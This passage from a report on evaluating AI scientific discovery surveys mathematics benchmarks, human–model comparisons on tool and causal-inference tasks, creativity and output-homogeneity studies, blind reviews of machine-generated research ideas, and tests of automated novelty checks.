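The set of problems has changed as well. Brian had expected a solution to his conjecture to be publishable in a specialist journal, but in July Epoch removed the problem because it was not notable enough in hindsight. In March, Epoch had removed another problem that AI had solved, for a similar reason. A success rate based on the current list leaves out both successes. Epoch has also stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, which makes it harder to tell how often models fail.

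A model can fail a problem for reasons other than a lack of ability. Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers might not accept a correct solution, and a third because a counterexample small enough to check might not exist. Even when a problem has a solution, four attempts may be too few to find it.

OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, so it can generate and check far more than four attempts per problem. This does not contaminate the test in the usual sense, because the verifiers contain no solutions.

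### One budget for every model

A second Epoch benchmark comes close to giving every model the same open problems, budget and checker. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of the 652 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems they tested, solved two problems (3%).

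This is a real success rate, because it counts the failures. But Bloom picked the problems for their difficulty as well as their interest, and the list excludes every Erdős problem that AI had already solved. The low score is partly a result of this selection, and it doesn't measure the share of all open problems that AI can solve. It also dates from September 2026, before models such as GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

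### First Proof

The mathematicians who run First Proof use questions that they or their colleagues have solved but not published. This largely rules out memorised answers and guarantees that each problem has a solution. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' proofs of ten such problems. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution. Some proofs were flawless and others needed minor revisions. One took a different approach from the human solution and impressed the referees.

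The four systems together solved seven of the ten problems, so each may have solved fewer. In an earlier round in 2026, AI solved roughly six to eight of ten problems, but nobody graded that round formally. Each round had only ten problems, which is too few to show whether AI improved between them.

Human grading allows First Proof to include questions that a short program could not check, but it is laborious. The Fields Medallist Martin Hairer told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that an AI's proof is right. The organisers also need new problems for each round, because the old ones are no longer useful as tests once their solutions are public.

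A correct proof in First Proof is new to the model and to the published literature, but at least one person already had a proof. As with exam questions, the AI also has a hint that an answer exists. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run First Proof, points out that mathematicians do more than try to prove conjectures they are given. They also have to decide which questions are worth asking, which the AI doesn't have to do in First Proof.

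### Recall and discovery tests compared

The table compares a typical recall test with the main ways of testing discovery. "Repeatability" means how easily researchers can run a comparable test on a later model.

| Test | Answer key | Cost of checking | Contamination risk | Repeatability | What a score of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | Published facts | Very low | High once the questions are public | Easy, with the same questions | The model lacks the facts or declines to answer |
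| New papers (DBench-Bio) | Findings in recent papers | Low with a judge model | Low at first, then rising | Needs new papers for later models | The model cannot predict the findings, but experts might fail too |
| Models trained on old text | Historical discoveries | High, because experts must also look for leaks and hints | Depends on how well researchers filter the text | Needs a specially trained model | Possibly only that the model is too weak |
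| Hidden laws (SciLaws-Bench) | Laws invented for the test | Low with a program or judge model | Low while the laws stay secret | Easy, with new laws of similar difficulty | The model misses even the main trends, or its formula is invalid |
| Unpublished proofs (First Proof) | Proofs known to a few people | High, because specialists read each proof | Low for the first use | Needs new problems each round | The model fails at problems that people have solved |
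| Open problems (FrontierMath) | None | Low with a verifier or Lean | Low, unless someone has forgotten a published solution | Easy until somebody solves the problems | Very little, because the problems may be too hard for anyone or have no solution |

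## Controlled comparisons with children and adults

The results of a benchmark such as DBench-Bio are hard to interpret without human scores. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving people and models the same small task. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compared language models with young children on two such tasks: finding a substitute for a missing tool, and working out what makes an unfamiliar machine start. The children did better on both.

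### Choosing a substitute for a missing tool

In one problem, a person has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The pot has nothing to do with coffee, but it works because the cup fits inside it and the pot keeps the heat in. The lid goes with coffee but does not protect the hand, and the succulent does not help either.

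Yiu and colleagues asked two questions about each set of objects. One was which object goes best with the usual tool, which they treated as a test of imitation. The other was which object would solve the problem, which they treated as a test of innovation. Forty-two children aged three to seven and 30 adults took part. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, give the corresponding scores for GPT-4:

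| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the working substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |

The older GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the working substitute 58.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4 was about as good as adults at association but clearly worse at substitution. Gjerde and colleagues object to reading the substitution result as an inability to innovate, because GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children and the children were 10.5 points behind the adults, but nobody concludes that children can't innovate.

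### Finding out what starts a machine

A blicket detector is a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. Both the word and the machine are made up, so everyday knowledge helps little. Sometimes any single blicket starts the machine (an OR rule), and sometimes it takes a combination (an AND rule). When Kosoy and her colleagues let four-year-olds play with a virtual version, the children worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start the machine.

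The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including versions of GPT and Google's LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models struggled with these questions, but the comparison was less even than in the tool task because the children had chosen their own trials, while the models were only given descriptions of them. The invented word also did not fully prevent contamination, since some models cited the researchers' own published blicket papers as the source of their answers.

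### Transmission and contact with the world

Yiu and colleagues explain both results by treating language models as a cultural technology that, like writing, print and libraries, passes on what people already know. They call this imitation, which roughly covers what this report calls acquisition and mastery. In their account, innovation requires acting in a changing world, seeing what happens, and revising beliefs that turn out to be wrong. A model that learns only to predict text never does this. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu said of AI that "it is not an innovator". The subtitle of the journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, is more cautious and ends with "Cannot (Yet)".

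They also propose using models as evidence about learning in general. If a model trained on text can do something, that ability can come from imitation, and if it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. The method is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a later model's success at a task would be counted as evidence that the task can be learned by imitation, not as innovation.

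Swanson's work on fish oil does not fit the theory well. He formed his hypothesis by reading, without new observations or experiments, although testing it required a trial. Like Sutton's argument, the theory applies less to a system that can run experiments or receive rewards for results.

### The tool task with newer models

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new tool problems to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training, and made them harder by adding a second tempting but useless object. In one problem, the models had to choose an object for carrying water without a glass, and the choices included a plate, a fork and a swimming cap. GPT-4o picked the cap in every attempt, while GPT-3.5 picked it in 10% of attempts and often rejected it because a cap keeps water out.

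In their second experiment, 296 British adults each saw one of three versions of the test:

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option first | 86.0% | Not tested | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | Not tested |

When GPT-4o assessed each option before choosing, its score on the four-option version was not significantly different from that of the adults, but it still scored lower than they did with nine options. In the first experiment, both GPT models almost always got one item wrong. When asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler, while the models preferred a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing a ruler can cut soft food may require physical experience, though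 a peeler is not an unreasonable answer.

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, on about 14,000 problems that require choosing an object and the part of it that would do the job. On average, the ten models chose the intended object 51% of the time, but both the intended object and part only 19%. GPT-5.2 got both right in 18% of cases, compared with 26% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

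Qian and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so these low scores do not show that the gap with people has reopened. The answer key may also be unreliable. GPT-5.2 generated the descriptions of the objects and problems, and a language model checked that no other object offered a better solution. Yet when GPT-5.2 was tested, it chose the key's answer less than a fifth of the time, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable alternatives.

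### The machine task with newer models

Yiu and Gopnik also worked on a fairer version of the machine task, reported in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). Adults and models chose their own tests, and a new word, "nexiom", replaced "blicket". Two of four objects were nexioms. There were 32 possible explanations at the start, because each object might or might not be a nexiom (2⁴ = 16 combinations) and the rule might be AND or OR.

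The researchers measured how much each test narrowed the possibilities:

information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test / explanations left after it)

A test that halves the number of remaining explanations gives the learner one bit of information. The OR rule is easier to find because a single nexiom is enough to start the machine. Under the AND rule, testing objects one at a time never starts it, so the learner has to try combinations.

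A success meant naming both nexioms and the rule:

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

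GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues describe the strongest models as approaching human performance but remaining below the "top" human participants on the AND rule. They defined top participants as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's successful searches under the AND rule took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the six top participants. The model results come from a small sample of six puzzles, each repeated four times.

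The experiment also showed that the 2023 comparison may have depended heavily on who did the testing. Under the AND rule, adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who only watched the same tests and 12% for adults who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. The models in 2023 were in the same position as the adults who only watched, although Samiei and colleagues found that current models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests.

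Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder version of the task in which the rule changes partway through. A four-stage plan for exploring improved the results, as did a monitor that checked for signs that an old rule had stopped working and, when it found them, alerted the agent that the rule appeared to have changed. However, the monitor's designers had supplied the key idea, that the rule could change, in advance.

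The gap between models and adults found in 2023 has closed on the four-option tool task and, for the best models, on the standard machine task. It is less clear whether models have caught up with children, because none of these retests gave children the same task. This matters especially for the AND rule, because preschoolers in earlier experiments sometimes inferred it more readily than adults did. Practice on similar puzzles may also explain some of the models' progress. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for reinforcement learning, can generate blicket puzzles automatically, so a developer could train a model on any number of them.

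### Uses for a brick and lists of unrelated words

Standard creativity tests have no single right answer. In the alternative uses task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Judges or a scoring program rate the uses for originality. In the divergent association task, people list ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, v, and measures how similar every pair of words is. With ten words there are 45 pairs, and the version in *CreativityPrism* (2025) amounts to

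score = 1 − (sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over the 45 pairs) / 45

The cosine is close to 1 for words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", and lower for unrelated ones. If the average cosine is 0.2, the score is 0.8.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on this test. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a much larger comparison, which used word lists from 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses and found that people scored slightly higher on average. Sample sizes for alternative uses are much smaller. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) matched 481 human sets of uses for a brick or a knife with 481 from GPT-5 mini. It also compared 240 of the human sets, all for a brick, with one set from each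 of 66 models.

These tests measure the ability to move away from the obvious, which helps in producing candidate ideas, but they don't measure discovery because they leave out checking those ideas. A list of ten nouns cannot be true or false because it makes no claim about the world. Moon and colleagues give breaking up a brick to make dye as an example of an unusual use, but a rater can find that original without knowing whether the dye would work. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) argues that the word test mainly captures novelty, and compares models with a program that draws random words from a dictionary, which can list words with very different meanings without any creativity.

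### One good answer and many similar ones

A score for a single answer also doesn't measure whether a model would give other people the same answer. According to Patel and colleagues, one study found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of models' lists of unrelated words. Each list can still score well, because "ocean" may be far in meaning from the other nine words.

In a 2024 experiment on short stories, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who had access to AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers judged more creative and better written than those of writers working alone. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to each other.

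Extra attempts at a discovery help less when they are similar to one another. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of thinking of the right hypothesis, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If they all use the same suggestion from a model, and it has a 1% chance of being right, the group's chance is still 1%. Real cases lie between these two.

Moon and colleagues tested whether the ideas missing from AI answers were good ones by measuring how far each human answer lay from the common clusters of AI answers. An answer counted as further away if it was isolated or did not fit neatly into any one cluster. Human answers were much more spread out than the models' answers. Among 8,681 college admissions essays, creativity ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation of distance from the AI essays. For solutions to a problem between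 people, those further from the AI answers were more original, but distance had almost no relationship with quality or effectiveness.

The last result is the most relevant to discovery, since an unusual answer should look original almost by definition. The ideas that AI rarely produced were no worse than the others, but no better on this measure. Among the models' own answers, those that added more to the range of ideas were rated little or no more original. A model can apparently get a high rating by expressing a common idea in an unusual way.

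### How alike are the models?

The best-known study of this sameness, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), covered more than 70 language models. In its main example, researchers asked 25 of them 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also found that a single model's answers to the same question were usually very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

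Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones instead of two clusters. A river was the metaphor for time in 90.2% of the answers, and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers still vary little, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same question, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than people or just reflect them.

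Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection is to the baseline behind the figure of 0.8. The original study used answers to unrelated questions, which have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.11. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared different ideas in answer to the same question, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than this new baseline, but by less than the first comparison suggested.

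Answers from different companies' models appear to be growing more similar. Patel and colleagues gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different companies released around the same time. On the alternative uses task, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 more varied prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too, since models that had only settled on a similar way of writing lists would also appear to have converged. Moon and colleagues provide the human comparison that the earlier study lacked, at least for uses of a brick, and found that their 66 models together covered a narrower range than people did.

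### Attempts to increase variety

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, and tried five other wordings, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid what most language models would write. To count ideas, they used an effective number:

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4. With the best wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this change was not statistically significant. Part of the apparent gain in variety was therefore in the wording of the answers.

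*IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for design ideas. Its prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but the models kept proposing digital and technological solutions. The problem also remained when people worked with a model. Moon and colleagues compared 193 people who listed uses for a fork on their own with 100 who had help from GPT-4, and the unaided lists covered a wider range. None of these remedies changed the model itself, so training might still solve the problem.

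### Short tasks and ordinary participants

Experiments like these give people and models the same problem and options and count failures as well as successes, which is rare in reports of AI discoveries. If the items are newly written, the model's answer was probably new to it. But the tool and machine tasks, like the 2014 test, have known answers, so a correct answer is never new to the world. An idea from the open-ended tasks might be new to the world, but the judges rate how original it seems and do not search for it in earlier work.

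The human side of the comparison is becoming harder to control. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but decided not to use them because they suspected a language model had written most of them. Data collected before chatbots were common avoid this problem, but the questions may since have entered the models' training data.

The participants are also mostly members of the public. In Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment, they spent about six minutes on 20 problems. For scientific work, it would be fairer to compare models with specialists who have time to think, as in the blind comparisons of research proposals. Most adults never discover anything new to the world, so a model that matches them on a six-minute test might never do so either.

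## Research ideas by machines and experts, judged blind

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, some reviewed them, and some did both. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each proposal, and on average they rated the machine's ideas as more novel than the specialists'.

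### The 2024 comparison

Forty-nine experts each proposed a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or making answers more factual. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

The machine's proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. The model searched an academic index for up to 120 papers on a topic and ranked them.
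2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, with ten of the top-ranked papers in front of it each time.
3. A program removed near-duplicates, and the model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals.
4. The model compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the ones that won most often went to the reviewers.

Chenglei Si also picked a second set of machine ideas by hand, to see how much a better selection would help. A language model then rewrote every proposal, human or machine, in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell the machine proposals from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

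Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| | Experts' ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the model | Machine ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The 0.8-point lead in novelty is a little under half a standard deviation. It was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review as a separate data point, used one average per idea, or used one average per reviewer. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant in any of these tests.

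The experts may not have offered their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. They scored 56.1% on a measure of agreement where chance gives 50%, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of finished papers on language models at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

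The model wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. The share of new ideas kept falling as the model wrote more, so a longer run would mostly have produced repeats.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

A proposal can be new and still not work, so in a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 experts carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ideas. The experts chose topics and received an idea at random, without knowing whether a human or a machine had produced it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results, which other experts reviewed blind.

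| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine ideas also ended up with lower scores, but these final differences were not significant when each project's scores were averaged into one. The experiment therefore shows that the machine ideas lost their lead, but it is much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

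This is partly because reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. One wrote of a machine idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They complained, for example, that one machine idea did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

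Some machine proposals also included work that was too large for a small project. In one, native speakers of several languages were to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six machine ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the machine ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

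Luck may explain some of the 1.9-point fall in the machine ideas' effectiveness score, but about half a point at most. Ideas that happen to get generous first ratings tend to score lower the second time. The 24 machine ideas averaged 6.00 for effectiveness before anyone tried them, while the two full sets of machine ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5.

### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written research documents were copies and to look for the originals. The documents were 36 new proposals made with the program from the 2024 study, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from The AI Scientist, a system that runs whole research projects.

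The experts gave a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and 4 if it had taken much of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. These authors confirmed the grades of seven documents graded 5 and five graded 4, which together make up 24% of all the documents. The share is 36% if it includes the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

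People who are told to expect copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the grade by two points or more. The 24% already accounts for these changes. A bigger limitation is that nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way, so the study cannot show that machines copy more than people do. A match shows that the idea was not new, but it does not prove that the model took the method from that paper, since the model could have arrived at the same combination independently.

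Reviewers in the 2024 study sometimes looked for earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to a paper as a reason for doubting an idea's novelty. But they spent only about half an hour on each review, had several other qualities to score, and had no particular reason to suspect copying. The machine proposals also used different terms from the papers they resembled, so a reviewer who did not already know those papers would have had trouble finding them.

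### How a copied proposal passes a novelty check

One of the four published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave it a 5, because each part of its method corresponded to a part of *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues agreed. Yet the proposal had passed an automatic novelty check:

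1. A language model writes search queries based on the proposal, and stops after finding 100 papers or searching ten times.
2. It keeps the ten papers that seem most relevant.
3. It compares the proposal with each of the ten, and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same.

The proposal used the term "resonance graph" where the earlier paper used "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly things are connected. Queries about resonance could easily miss a paper that never uses the word. If that paper is not among the final ten, the model can compare the proposal correctly with all ten and still judge a copy to be novel.

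Gupta and Pruthi do not report which step failed for this proposal, but their other tests suggest that searching is the main problem. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it received the original paper alongside, but only 51.3% when it had to search for it. If r is the chance that the search finds the original and d the chance that the model then recognises the match, a copy gets through with probability

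1 − r × d

With d at 0.888, a detection rate of 51.3% implies that r is about 0.58, so the search missed the original about four times in ten. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi submitted.

### Stronger models in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested newer models on a smaller task, proposing a research question without a method for answering it. They took 746 well-cited computer science papers published since January 2025 and used language models to reconstruct the questions behind them. For each paper, they then gave six models the earlier work it had built on and asked for five questions.

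Two experts compared 50 of the published questions with GPT-5.5's best attempts, without knowing which was which, and chose the less obvious one in each pair. One expert chose the published question in 78% of cases and GPT-5.5's in 14%. The other chose the published question in 56% and GPT-5.5's in 38%. They called the rest ties. The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions too narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read.

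This does not mean that machine ideas have become worse since 2024. The experts in the 2024 study had submitted fairly ordinary ideas, while GPT-5.5's ideas were compared with questions that had led to successful papers. A model had also reconstructed those questions from the finished papers, which may have made them sharper than the researchers' original questions. Two experts are also very few, especially since they agreed only 60% of the time.

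Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, which compares machine ideas with what researchers published afterwards. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 ideas based on each of 30 papers from a 2025 conference. A second model then checked the contributions in each idea against papers published after March 2026, by which time Sonnet's training data had ended, and against a collection of earlier related papers. For 407 of the 3,000 ideas, it found at least one contribution in the later papers and none in the earlier ones.

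Human annotators, who were stricter, read 45 of these ideas alongside similar earlier papers and judged only 28 to be new. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, Liu, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 60% of the whole set were new, or about 8% of the original 3,000. This is still evidence that a model can anticipate unpublished research. But a single matching contribution was enough for an idea to count as a match, and an idea missing from the collection could have appeared elsewhere.

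### Whether models can judge novelty

A system that generates thousands of ideas needs an inexpensive way to discard those that aren't new, and developers often use another language model for this. In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, two language models judged the same 50 pairs of questions as the experts and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and the published one in 8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 52% of cases and the published one in 18%.

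Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, introduced RINoBench, which compares models' judgements of novelty with those of ICLR reviewers. A model reads a summary of an idea and the abstracts of about 25 related papers, then rates the idea's novelty from 1 to 5. The main score, macro F1, averages a measure of accuracy over the five grades so that rare grades count as much as common ones. GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models, at 17.2 out of 100. No model identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had considered not novel at all.

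These scores are even worse than they look, because someone choosing grades at random would score about 18.5, given how many test ideas there are in each grade. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 grades on average, which Schopf and Färber describe as relatively low, but giving every idea a 3 would reduce the error to 0.86. Yet the models wrote convincing explanations. GPT-5's covered about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known, so a reader who checked only the explanations would have greatly overestimated the model.

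In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assessed models' explanations of novelty. They gave models the passages describing what was new in 1,684 language-processing papers, and compared the models' comments with those of the papers' reviewers. They concluded that current models have a limited understanding of novelty, and that models specially trained to write reviews often failed to follow instructions. But the models saw only each paper's own claims, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could find earlier work. The correctness score is also lenient. It compares only the shares of positive, neutral and negative comments, so a model could get full marks even if it praised and criticised the wrong things.

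Novelty scores can also be tested without relying on reviewers' opinions. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) changed the collection of earlier papers and checked whether a paper's novelty score moved in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the collection should lower the paper's score. A simple program that measures how close a paper is to the most similar one in the collection passed this test every time with an exact copy and 99% of the time with a paraphrase. The program passed only 66% of the time when Liu and Zhai instead scattered a quarter of the paper's claims across several other papers. The novelty check from The AI Scientist, which uses a language model, passed 70% of the time with an exact copy and 50% with the scattered claims.

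A check that rejected everything would catch every copy, so it also matters how many new ideas a check throws away. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov, on 380 disguised versions of recent papers. They ran each check with the original paper in the collection and again without it. They also tried the checks on 400 of the ideas that later papers had partly realised. Five of the results were:

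| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original present | Disguised papers rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2024 study by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The check from the 2024 study discarded only about 1% of proposals when it ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an open search. In this test, it ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small collection of closely related papers, and it rejected nearly everything. The same procedure can evidently be far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the setting.

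ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims, looks for earlier papers that cover each one, and gives the evidence to a judge model. It did well on disguised papers, but the collections it searched held at most 20 papers, so the original was easy to find. It did much worse on ideas a model had produced in the ordinary way. People checked 45 later-realised ideas and judged that 17 had been done before, but ClaimNov rejected none of those 17. In a separate group, a variant of ClaimNov rejected only one of nine such ideas. These samples are small, but they are closer than deliberately disguised papers to what a working system has to filter.

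The five studies compare as follows:

| Study | Data | Systems tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schopf and Färber | 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions, 2022–23 | Seven models, including GPT-5 | Ratings no better than guessing |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference, with reviews | General models such as GPT-5, and models trained to review | Limited understanding of novelty |
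| Sinhahajari and colleagues | 1,434 questions from 746 recent papers | Six models as writers, two as judges | Judges favoured machine questions, and experts favoured published ones |
| Liu and Zhai | Papers from ten areas of AI research | Ten novelty measures | The best measures caught copies but often missed scattered overlap |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 1,060 proposals | Seven existing checks and ClaimNov | Most checks that caught copies also rejected many new ideas |

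All five use research on computing, mostly on AI itself. A possible reason for the poor results is that reviews written by models focus on technical validity and address novelty less than experts' reviews do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence for this in its survey of related work.

### What a novelty rating measures

Blind review prevents people from marking an idea up or down because a machine wrote it, but their novelty scores may still reflect more than novelty. In the follow-up by Si and colleagues, the novelty score of the machine ideas fell by a full point after researchers tried them. Poor results probably made the ideas seem less original, since the core methods had not changed and an idea's originality does not depend on how well it works. The new reviewers may have known of different earlier work, but the human ideas had almost the same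 novelty score before and after.

Liu and Zhai found that conference reviews also mix novelty with quality. They selected 200 papers whose reviewers agreed that technical novelty was either high or low. For 93.5% of these papers, the novelty rating matched the decision to accept or reject. The scores from one automatic measure, RAG-Novelty, had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings. This correlation barely changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the information about related papers with information about papers related to a different paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone. The measure had apparently learned to detect quality rather than novelty.

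A high blind rating therefore shows that an idea seemed new to a few informed people. That helps researchers decide what to look at next, but they still need a search to check whether the idea appears in earlier work and an experiment to check whether it works. Researchers have mostly applied these checks to different ideas. Gupta and Pruthi traced the sources of only four proposals from the 2024 study, so their results don't show how many of the 24 machine ideas that researchers spent months testing were already in print.

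## The record in mathematics

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's open problems, when it had found existing solutions in published papers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859, so there was no published proof for Claude to find.

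### Solutions that were already in print

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the conjectures left by Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* counts 1,179 of them, ranging from minor curiosities to central problems. When Bloom marked a problem as open, he meant that he did not know of a solution, so one might already have been published.

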